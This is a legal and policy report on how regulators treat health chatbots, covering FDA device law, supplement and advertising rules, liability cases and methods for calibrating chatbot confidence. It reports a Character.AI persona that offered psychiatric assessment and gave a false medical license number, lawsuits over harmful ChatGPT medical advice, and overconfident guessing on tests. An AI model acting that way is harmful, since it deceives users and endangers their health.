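eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the federal rule at 21 CFR 801.4, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those responsible for a product's labeling. Their statements can show this intent, but so can the product's design and the circumstances of its sale, including the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose it does not advertise. When the FDA last amended the rule, one commenter argued that only promotional claims should count. The agency disagreed in the Federal Register's *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021), citing legislative history that treats consumers' actual use as relevant. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2021) lists other possible evidence, including internal company documents.

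The rule does protect a company from being assigned a new intended use solely because it knows that health care providers are using its device in an unapproved way. But this protection applies only to devices already lawfully on the market for some medical use, and only to use by health care providers. It would not help OpenAI, whose chatbot has no FDA authorization and whose users are mostly consumers.

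The argument is weaker where it infers intent from knowledge. Under the rule, known use "may" show intent, so it is only one piece of evidence for the FDA to weigh. Search engine companies also knowingly let people look up their symptoms, yet few people would call a search engine a medical device. Not blocking such use is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of a diagnostic purpose.

ChatGPT's features are better evidence of medical intent. OpenAI invites users to connect medical records and ask about test results, and it has published scores for how well its models detect warning signs. Regulators could read those scores as proof that the company designed the chatbot to assess illness. OpenAI could reply that any responsible maker would test for missed warning signs because people will ask about symptoms anyway. If safety testing counted heavily as evidence of medical intent, companies would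 have a reason to do less of it or to keep the results private.

Even if the chatbot is a device, the FDA may not have to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row wanted the agency to stop states from using drugs for lethal injection that it had not approved for that purpose. The Supreme Court ruled that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Martin and Peile make a good case that the FDA could regulate ChatGPT Health, but a much weaker case that it must do so.

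Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner when the January guidance came out, took the opposite view of what the agency should do. In a television interview that Karow quotes, he said that companies did not need FDA regulation if their product was "simply providing information". He presented the revised guidance on decision support, issued the same day, as a way to cut unnecessary rules and promote innovation.

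Others have argued more fully for light regulation. Whoop argued that people make better decisions with access to wellness information. Karow thought that a person with hypertension who saw a worrying estimate would probably seek proper testing, so the feature might do more good than harm. That is plausible for a high reading, but the problem described in the warning letter was falsely low readings, which give the user no reason to seek a test.

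Makary's phrase also describes the law too broadly. No exclusion covers software merely because it provides information, and the guidance he released keeps treatment advice and references to specific diseases outside the sensor policy. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found many existing policies still in place and no fundamental move toward deregulation. Information can also be dangerous, since a person who follows advice to stop taking epilepsy medicine can die.

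### The FDA's discussion paper

By August 2026 Makary had left, and Kyle Diamantas was acting FDA commissioner. On 18 August the agency published a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions about devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The web page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not draft guidance and proposes no change in policy.

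The paper suggests judging the risk of each function by how independently the software acts and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong answer. At the lowest level of independence, the software gives information, such as a score for future heart disease risk, without directing the user. At the next level, it directs an action, such as going to an emergency department. Above that, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts alone.

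Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some examples from the FDA's paper. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low. Advice about whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust an insulin dose, ranks high even though the software only supplies words. The FDA may rank advice to patients higher than the same advice to doctors, because patients are less able to spot an error. It is also considering a higher rank for software that analyzes lab tests, because users often cannot check the results themselves.

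Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an answer can become more directive by being specific and personal, even without words such as "should" or "recommend". Accounts differ on how firmly the FDA takes the view that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive. Innolitics reports this view without qualification, Hall Render writes that the phrase "may not" help, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes the point as still under consideration. If the FDA adopts this view, makers of chatbots that are medical devices could no longer rely on a closing disclaimer to lower their products' risk rating.

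A chatbot may also begin a conversation with general facts and end it with instructions, so the FDA proposes to assess realistic exchanges from start to finish. Bowen Wan's family alleges that her conversations with ChatGPT changed in a similar way.

The paper proposes a testing process modeled on the way doctors qualify. A maker would first put the finished product, not just the language model inside it, through a set of standard tests. The paper lists ten possible elements, and the product's purpose and risk would determine which ones apply.

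| Area | What the tests would check |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies without over-reassuring or over-alarming; staying within the product's purpose without refusing too much; showing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians when necessary |
| Clinical skill | Current medical knowledge, including interactions; asking for missing information; calculating doses and converting units; communicating clearly |
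| Generalizability | Consistent answers when users repeat or reword a question; similar performance across groups of users |
| Acting on the user's behalf | Planning safely, noticing errors in other software, and pausing for human approval before steps that cannot be undone |

Many of these tests check for errors that researchers have already found in chatbots, such as the hematocrit range given in the wrong unit and the different answers to repeated questions about sleep.

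The maker would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. It might run the product on past patients' questions, or let it answer live questions while hiding the answers from patients and staff. It could also use actors trained to play patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or run a prospective study, possibly a randomized trial. The FDA does not expect every product to need a prospective study, but the Oxford-led experiment is a reason to want one for products that patients use alone.

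The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the tests regularly, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Monitoring could detect problems that appear after the underlying model's developer updates it, since a wellness company may not control these updates or even know about them. It could also start to provide the missing data on errors and injuries.

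Innolitics strongly favors this exchange, but it sells testing and regulatory services to device makers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful. She notes that the FDA has offered similar exchanges before but been reluctant to make them in practice, and that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. She also objects that the paper discusses testing before explaining how a maker should specify what an open-ended system must do, since the standards for passing would come from that specification.

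The FDA discussion paper's greatest limitation for most wellness chatbots is that it applies only to devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not say which chatbot functions are devices. A company could give highly directive advice about supplements and never face these tests if the FDA treated its product as general wellness.

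### After the comment deadline

The comment period closed on 19 October. *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asked the agency not to extend the word "device" to software outside the legal definition. According to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026), groups representing health care providers argued that developers should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best placed to evaluate the tools they build.

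*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA was still planning to develop its policy on 3 November. Covington expects that formal guidance could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents came several years later.

Companies can seek authorization in the meantime. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics cites the FDA's December 2025 clearance of UpDoc, a narrow, clinician-supervised product that uses a language model.

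### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU also defines a medical device by its purpose, but relies more on what the maker says that purpose is. Its Medical Device Regulation determines the purpose from the label, instructions, promotional material and the maker's clinical evaluation. Evidence that customers use a chatbot for diagnosis therefore carries less weight than it can under the US rule. The regulation's preamble also states that general-purpose software and software for lifestyle and well-being are not medical devices.

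But the EU is often stricter once a maker claims a medical purpose. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The EU has no equivalent of the US exclusion for clinical decision support. In 2017 its Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. A chatbot sold for checking supplements against a user's medicines would closely resemble that software.

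Great Britain's rules come from older EU directives and define a medical device similarly, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, does not accept a general disclaimer if the maker states or implies a medical purpose elsewhere. But Britain's older rules place much health software in the lowest risk class, where makers can certify their own products.

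## Which other rules govern what a wellness chatbot says?

A wellness chatbot that isn't covered by the rules for medical devices is still subject to other laws. Lawmakers wrote most of these to regulate laboratories, supplement sellers, advertisers and doctors, and none suits chatbots well. Advertising law comes closest to requiring good evidence for a recommendation, but it applies mainly to companies that are selling something.

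Suppose a company sells a blood panel, a chatbot that explains the results, and its own brand of magnesium. A customer has her blood drawn, a laboratory analyzes it, the chatbot reads the results and suggests magnesium for better sleep, and she buys a bottle. Different US rules apply at each step.

| Step | Main US rules | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Blood draw | State laws on who may order tests and draw blood | Whether she had any reason to take the test |
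| Laboratory analysis | Federal laboratory certification | Whether the result matters for her health, and what anyone later tells her about it |
| Chatbot's interpretation | Device law, if the FDA enforces it; state laws on unlicensed practice and on posing as a professional | How accurate a chatbot must be if it openly presents itself as software |
| Supplement suggestion | Advertising law, if the chatbot works for a seller | Suggestions from an independent chatbot |
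| Sale | Federal supplement law | Whether the pill works, because no agency checks this before sale |

### The blood draw and the analysis

Some states let people order many blood tests themselves, while others require a licensed clinician, so companies that sell nationwide often pay outside clinicians to approve orders. Anna Wexler, who studies medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, told Michigan Public that a company may then say it is only a platform and deny responsibility for the medical side. As a result, a customer may have trouble holding anyone accountable for a bad decision.

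The laboratory analysis has much stricter rules. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), a laboratory needs a federal certificate to test human samples for health purposes. For all but the simplest tests, it must employ qualified staff and run quality controls. For many tests, it must also analyze samples from an outside program that checks its results. It must make its reference intervals available and promptly report results that suggest immediate danger.

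CLIA helps ensure that the measurement is sound, but not that the result means anything for the customer's health. Its rules generally don't extend past the laboratory's report, so they don't prevent a wellness company from adding a narrower "optimal" range or a chatbot from misreading the result.

The FDA tried to extend its own oversight to laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs. Routine tests such as cholesterol usually use FDA-cleared kits, but the Galleri multi-cancer test went on sale as a laboratory-developed test. In May 2024 the agency issued a rule that would have phased in device requirements for such tests over four years. A federal judge in Texas struck it down on 31 March 2025, ruling that devices are physical products and that these tests are professional services. The FDA did not appeal and formally withdrew the rule that September. A laboratory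 can therefore still sell a test it designed without first showing the FDA that the test identifies the disease.

A chatbot maker might argue that it, too, provides a service and not a device. That argument is weaker for software, because in 2016 Congress listed the kinds of software that are not devices, which implies that other software can be a device.

Laboratory results often have weaker privacy protection once a person shares them with a wellness chatbot. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers most health care providers and insurers and the companies that handle data for them. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that it typically does not apply to consumer products such as ChatGPT Health. Other laws may apply, including the Federal Trade Commission's rule on reporting breaches of health data and state laws such as the California Consumer Privacy Act.

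### What a supplement seller may claim

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 lets companies sell supplements without first proving to the FDA that they work. It also permits structure/function claims, which describe an effect on the normal body without mentioning a disease. "Supports restful sleep" is usually a structure/function claim, while "treats insomnia" is a disease claim. If a seller makes a disease claim, the FDA may treat the supplement as an unapproved drug.

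A company that makes a structure/function claim on a label must have evidence that the claim is true, but it does not have to send that evidence to the FDA. It must notify the agency within 30 days of first marketing the product with the claim, and the label must carry a disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not meant to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. As with the FDA's wellness policy, a seller can often comply by choosing vaguer words, even if the evidence for "supports restful sleep" is no better than the evidence for "treats insomnia".

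These disclaimer and notification procedures are designed for a short, fixed list of claims, but a chatbot can write a new one for every customer. If each answer counted as labeling, the company would have to attach the disclaimer to it and notify the FDA of its wording, even if only one customer had read it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sets a higher standard for advertising. An advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a claim before making it. For health claims, the FTC requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence", meaning research that qualified experts have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. In December 2022, the agency replaced its 1998 guide for supplement advertisers with the *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, which also covers health apps and diagnostic tests.

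Under this guidance, an advertiser generally needs randomized controlled trials in people to support a claimed health benefit. The trials must match the claim, so a study showing that vitamin D pills raise blood levels would not support a promise of fewer fractures. The FTC also says that words such as "may" and "helps" probably don't make it clear enough that the evidence is weak. ChatGPT used phrases like these in most of its answers about best-selling supplements in Japan.

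The FTC's guidance is not binding, and courts can limit what the agency demands. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the juice company POM Wonderful had made deceptive claims about heart disease and prostate cancer. The court let the FTC require one randomized trial to support the company's future disease claims, but not two.

The FTC standard comes closer than any other US rule to banning unsupported recommendations, but companies and regulators developed it around claims about products. "Your results show that you need magnesium" is also a claim about one person, and trials alone cannot support that. The FTC could reasonably also require evidence from that person's own data, though its guidance does not discuss claims that a model writes for one user.

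### Advertising, labeling, advice or protected speech?

The legal status of a chatbot's claim that "magnesium will fix your sleep" depends largely on who runs the chatbot and who profits from magnesium sales.

If the company selling the magnesium runs the chatbot, the sentence is probably advertising. A salesperson can break the FTC Act in a private conversation, so it's no defense that only one person saw the claim. The FTC also doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The company's main difficulty would be that it needed evidence before making the claim, but nobody there knew what the chatbot would write. It could solve this by letting the chatbot make only claims that staff had already checked.

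A chatbot's answer could also count as labeling. In *Kordel v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court ruled that pamphlets explaining a seller's health products were labeling even when he shipped them separately. The FDA has applied similar reasoning to sellers' websites. The 1994 supplement law exempts some scientific publications, but the seller must reprint them in full, present a balanced view and promote no particular brand. A chatbot's summary followed by a link to buy the company's own pills would not qualify for this exemption. If the chatbot promised that the pills would cure a disease, the FDA could use the answer as evidence that the company was selling an unapproved drug.

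The maker of an independent chatbot would face much less legal risk for the same sentence. If the maker sells no supplements and receives no payment for the recommendation, the answer is not an offer to sell, and the advertising and supplement rules would rarely apply. A commission on the sale would make those rules more likely to apply, because a paid recommendation can be advertising, and the FTC expects the seller or the recommender to disclose the payment.

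The maker of an independent chatbot must still tell the truth about the chatbot itself. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its answers were as good as a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000. A wellness company that promised "doctor-level" advice could face a similar case, even if the FTC didn't examine the chatbot's health answers.

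Makers of independent chatbots can also argue that the First Amendment protects the answers as speech. Their best precedent may be *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the publisher was not liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product and the publisher had no duty to check them.

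Unlike a book, which gives every reader the same text, a chatbot can tailor its advice to one user. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the law on investment advisers allowed an unregistered man to publish investment newsletters, largely because their advice was not tailored to individual clients. A chatbot's answer based on one woman's ferritin level and medication list is more like a consultation than a newsletter. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that Florida could stop an unlicensed health coach from selling personal dietary advice, because the state was regulating a profession and restricting speech only incidentally. Another court might disagree, because the Supreme Court said in 2018 that it had not recognized professional speech as a separate category with less protection.

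Only a few judges have considered how these arguments apply to chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, early in the case, to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. The suit, over a teenager's suicide, later settled, so no higher court reviewed the question. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense in a case about a mass shooting, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow is contesting it.

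In November, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a bill that would have made generative AI platforms warn users about possible errors (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She objected that it covered artistic and expressive content as well as factual answers, which could violate constitutional protections for free speech. A warning limited to health advice would at least avoid that objection.

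### Who is responsible for the answer?

A company that puts a chatbot in its own app will have trouble blaming the software for what it says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The claim was for a few hundred dollars and the ruling does not bind US courts, but the reasoning would apply equally well to a supplement seller.

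California's AB 316 has barred a similar defense since January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The injured person must still prove the rest of the case, including that the chatbot's advice caused the injury. If a wellness company licenses its model from a developer such as OpenAI, their contract may decide which company ultimately pays.

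Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act usually shields websites from liability for what their users post. This protection covers information that someone else provides. A chatbot's maker plays a much larger part in creating an answer than a forum does in creating a user's post, so the defense seems weak for chatbot makers. The courts have not settled the question.

Neither a court nor the FTC appears to have ruled on whether a health claim that a chatbot generated for one user was an advertisement or a supplement label. This may be partly because regulators can read a label or a website, but usually see a private conversation only if the user complains or a company hands over its records.

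### Posing as a professional

States have acted most clearly against chatbots that falsely claim to have medical licenses. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI from using titles or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is providing the advice. The state's professional licensing boards can enforce it. Delaware's HB 191 goes further, prohibiting any "nonhuman entity" from using protected health care titles, receiving a license or practicing medicine, according to Cooley (2026).

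In the leading court case, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 for unlicensed practice of medicine and asked for a preliminary injunction. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator searched the platform for "psychiatry", chose a character named Emilie, and told it that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The chatbot offered an assessment, agreed that it could judge whether medication might help, and gave a false Pennsylvania license number.

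Character.AI replied that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer. According to the law firm Dechert, the argument is that users who know they are reading fiction cannot reasonably rely on it. This argument may work better against an injured user than against Pennsylvania, because the state's law lets it seek an injunction without showing that anyone was injured. There appears to have been no final ruling. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) found characters on five other sites that also gave false Pennsylvania license numbers.

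S7263A, a New York bill that has not become law, would prevent chatbot operators from avoiding liability with a disclaimer that users are talking to software. Dechert reports that penalties would reach up to $15,000 a day and that the state Senate passed the bill in May 2026. However, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) still lists it in committee, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) dates its move to the Rules Committee to 5 June.

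Several states restrict AI therapy chatbots as a category. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These laws concern mental health care, so they would rarely apply to advice about ferritin or magnesium. Utah has tried a more cooperative approach and agreed to terms that give the mental health app ElizaChat some regulatory flexibility.

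### Practicing medicine without claiming a license

Most wellness chatbots do not claim to be doctors, so rules about medical titles hardly affect them, but laws on unlicensed medical practice might. Pennsylvania's definition of medicine includes "the preservation of the health of man", which, read literally, would cover much ordinary wellness advice. Courts are unlikely to read it that broadly, because books, trainers and shop assistants give such advice too.

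Cooley distinguishes general stress-management tips from a conversation in which the chatbot asks about symptoms, offers a diagnosis or recommends treatment. It advises companies to enforce that distinction in the model rather than rely on a disclaimer, which may even show that the company knew the law. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* adds that marketing and the user's experience can make a chatbot resemble a professional service. On this view, it is risky for a chatbot to diagnose iron deficiency and recommend a dose, even if it has just described itself as software.

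Two of the lawsuits over serious injuries will test this theory. CBS News reports that Scott Winters, who survived a blood clot in his lungs, accuses ChatGPT of practicing medicine without a license. Bowen Wan's parents make the same accusation about the schedule for reducing her epilepsy medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. No published ruling appears to have decided whether an ordinary chatbot that doesn't claim to have a license can break these laws.

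### Product liability and consumer protection

An injured user can also argue that the chatbot is a defective product. Under strict product liability, the user would have to prove that a defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. US courts have traditionally applied this rule to physical goods and disagree about whether it covers software. In the Character.AI case from Florida, the judge allowed product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. A user who received bad advice about iron might therefore have a stronger case if she challenges a design that ignored her medication list, rather than only the answer.

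State attorneys general can sue without waiting for an individual injury claim. Florida sued OpenAI for deceptive practices on 1 June 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), from the Florida Attorney General's Office, calls it the first such suit by a state. Eight more states filed separate suits in their own courts on 14 October. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and allege that the chatbot can give dangerous medical advice.

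These cases mostly concern children, mental health and OpenAI's own promises. If the states win, companies will have to be more careful about describing a chatbot as safe, but the judgments may do little to clarify how much evidence is needed to suggest a supplement.

### Federal attempts to override state law

The federal government could still remove some of the state rules. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy. According to Cooley, the order directs the Justice Department to challenge some state laws in court and asks for a proposal that Congress could enact, but it does not itself override state laws. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states had kept legislating.

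In June 2026, one House member from each party released a draft bill that would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A state ban on chatbots that claim fake medical licenses might survive, because it concerns how companies use a model rather than how they develop it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would override state AI laws and give AI companies a federal duty of care. Congress has enacted neither draft.

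Older state laws on medical practice, consumer protection and injuries might stay in force even under a broad override of AI laws, because they apply to everyone. That would depend largely on the final wording.

### The European Union

EU law is stricter than US law about what a supplement seller may claim. Under a 2006 regulation, companies may not make a health claim about a food or supplement in commercial communications unless the EU has authorized it, normally after the European Food Safety Authority has assessed the evidence. A seller may state that magnesium "contributes to a reduction of tiredness and fatigue" if the product contains enough of it. No authorized claim links magnesium to sleep, so a seller's chatbot could not recommend the seller's magnesium for sleep. But the EU has left about 2,000 claims about plant products undecided, and companies may keep using many of them in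 the meantime.

A chatbot could repeat an authorized claim exactly and still make an unsupported recommendation, because the wording about tiredness doesn't show that a tired woman with normal magnesium will feel better if she takes more. The regulation also covers only commercial communications so, like US advertising law, it mostly doesn't apply to independent chatbots.

The EU's AI Act adds few requirements for an ordinary wellness chatbot. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A chatbot that only gives lifestyle advice would normally not face the stricter duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management and human oversight. Those duties would apply to a chatbot that is also a medical device needing outside assessment. They were due to begin for such devices in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European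 Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028.

Injured users may benefit more from the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, so courts there will not have to decide whether it is one. But its preamble excludes information as such. A company could argue that a wrong answer about magnesium is only information, and the user would have to show that the answer resulted from a defect in the software.

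## How can a chatbot match the strength of its claims to the evidence?

The law rarely requires the maker of an independent chatbot to have good evidence for its advice, so the maker largely decides how confident the advice sounds. The maker should account for two kinds of uncertainty. The chatbot may get facts wrong, such as what a trial found. Even if its facts are right, the trials may be too small or too poorly run to show whether a treatment works.

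If a chatbot is 95% sure, and correct, that the research on magnesium and sleep is weak, it should say so firmly and recommend magnesium cautiously or not at all. A chatbot can also be unsure of something that researchers know well, such as the dose of iron in a published trial. Looking up the trial would resolve that uncertainty, but researchers would need to run better trials to find out whether magnesium helps people sleep.

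### Measuring calibration

To measure whether a chatbot is right as often as its confidence implies, researchers collect many of its claims, record its confidence in each, and check which are correct. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims. It is 90% confident in 60 of them, and 70% of those are correct. It is 60% confident in the other 40, and 55% of those are correct.

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers group the claims by confidence, find the gap in each group, and weight it by the group's share of the claims:

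Expected calibration error = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.55| = 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14

The chatbot's confidence is therefore off by 14 percentage points on average, and here it is too high in both groups. The measure can miss errors that cancel out. If a chatbot is overconfident about supplements and underconfident about medicines, a group that mixes the two may show no gap.

The Brier score is calculated for each claim separately and then averaged. Each claim's score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one, so a perfect score is 0. At 90% confidence, a correct claim scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81. The chatbot above averages 0.25, the same as if it had stated 50% confidence in every claim.

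If a claim has a chance q of being correct and the chatbot states p, its expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Lower scores are better, so the chatbot does best when p equals q, and overstating its confidence makes its expected score worse. Scores from different papers may not be comparable. A random guess among four options scores 0.1875 in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which scores only the chosen answer, but 0.75 in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), which adds up the errors for all four options.

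Good calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. The invented chatbot was right 64 times out of 100, so if it had stated 64% confidence in every claim, its calibration error would have been zero. But users could not have told its correct claims from its wrong ones by their confidence. Researchers therefore also measure how often a correct claim has higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. For the chatbot's original figures, the result is 58%, slightly better than the 50% expected from chance.

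### Where the confidence figure comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the chatbot for one. *ConfidenceBench* asks for an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. It scores a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favor models that refuse the hardest questions.

Medical studies give little reason to trust these stated numbers. In 2025, Omar and colleagues tested 12 language models on 1,965 clinical multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o answered 74% correctly with an average stated confidence of 63%, while Qwen2-7B, a small model, answered 46% correctly with an average stated confidence of 76%. GPT-4o's confidence was only about five points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, and no other model had a larger gap. These models are now old, but newer reviews reach similar conclusions. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) summarizes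 research on models that read medical images as well as text, and reports consistent overconfidence that gets worse on data unlike the training data.

A developer can instead ask the same question several times and check how often the answers agree. In *Calibrated?* (2026), researchers asked each medical question ten times, reshuffling the answer options, and converted the spread of answers into a confidence figure. Ten identical answers give 100%, a nine-to-one split gives about 77%, and an even split between two answers gives 50%. The researchers found that mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion distorted the models' accuracy and confidence. Agreement is also misleading when a model repeats the same mistake every time, such as double-counting steps recorded by both a phone and a watch.

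A chatbot's confidence can also be estimated from the probabilities the model gives to each fragment of text. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses the probability the model gives to the most likely listed answer. This works less well for free text, because the model may split its probability between "tired" and "fatigued" even when the meaning is not in doubt.

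Developers can correct a regularly overconfident model's probabilities with temperature scaling. They divide the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a single number, the temperature, chosen to fit a set of questions with known answers. For a true-or-false claim, this is the same as dividing the logarithm of the odds by the temperature. A temperature of about 2.6 would lower the invented chatbot's 90% to 70% and its 60% to 54%, almost removing its calibration error.

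Temperature scaling doesn't correct wrong answers or change which claims have the highest confidence scores. It also depends on the questions used to set it, so a temperature fitted to exam questions may fail on a user's questions about supplements. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* guards against an overly optimistic result by fitting the temperature on half of the questions and measuring the error on the other half, and it repeats this 20 times.

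### When to decline

A chatbot can also abstain, or decline to give an answer it can't support. Abstention makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves more questions unanswered. If the chatbot above had made only its 90% claims, its accuracy would have risen from 64% to 70%, but it would have dropped 40 claims, 22 of them correct. If it could have detected all its errors, it could have dropped only the 36 wrong claims.

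How confident a chatbot should be before it answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the chatbot should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%, the point at which the expected good and harm are equal (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4). An overconfident chatbot would misapply this rule by making claims it rates as 90% likely to be correct when only 70% of them are.

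*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual recall test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, shows how much leading models differ in their willingness to guess. Health is one of its six subject areas. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it partly answered or declined. At maximum effort, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At high effort, it was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

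A 59% rate does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published scores imply that it answers about 59 of every 100 questions correctly and 5 wrongly. A model that knew as much but guessed as often as GPT-6.2 Astra would answer 24 wrongly. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on the test, so a model can know a great deal and still guess too often.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. The firm removed the easiest questions in October, so the later rate of 59% does not show that OpenAI's models have become worse. The test measures recall, and a chatbot that looks up facts may guess less.

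A refusal can still be helpful if it explains what is missing. Google researchers designed Ask Coach, an assistant for Fitbit users, to do this. When the data are unavailable or too sparse for an analysis, it tells the user why it can't answer and suggests questions it can answer.

### Rating the medical evidence

Confidence figures measure whether a chatbot has its facts right. Medicine has a standard system for rating the quality of evidence, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Guideline groups use it to rate their certainty about a treatment's effect on one outcome as high, moderate, low or very low.

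Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Raters lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- The studies have flaws that could bias their results.
- Their results disagree without a good explanation.
- They tested different people, doses or outcomes from the ones in question.
- They included too few people to give a precise answer.
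- Researchers have probably left unfavorable results unpublished.

They can raise the rating of observational studies if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden a benefit rather than created one.

GRADE's guidance on wording gives each level of certainty its own phrasing, which a developer could require a chatbot to follow. The table applies this phrasing to the claim "Magnesium will fix your sleep". Each rewritten sentence assumes that the evidence has reached the corresponding level.

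| Certainty | The true effect is... | Permitted wording | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | close to the estimate | A plain statement | "Magnesium helps older adults with insomnia fall asleep about 17 minutes sooner on average." |
| Moderate | probably close to the estimate, but could be quite different | "Probably" | "Magnesium probably helps older adults with insomnia fall asleep somewhat sooner." |
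| Low | possibly quite different from the estimate | "May", with the weakness spelled out | "Magnesium may help older adults with insomnia fall asleep sooner, but the studies are weak and it may not help at all." |
| Very low | probably quite different from the estimate | "Very uncertain" | "The evidence is too uncertain to tell whether magnesium helps older adults with insomnia fall asleep sooner." |

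The 17-minute figure comes from a 2021 review by Mah and Pitre, who found three trials with 151 older adults in total. They rated the evidence low to very low, so it would justify only the last two sentences. The evidence is even weaker for a tired 40-year-old without insomnia, because the trials did not include people like her.

The low-certainty sentence describes the weakness of the evidence explicitly because the word "may" does not convey it well, as the Federal Trade Commission has warned advertisers. If a chatbot uses the same word for strong and weak evidence, users can't tell which they are getting.

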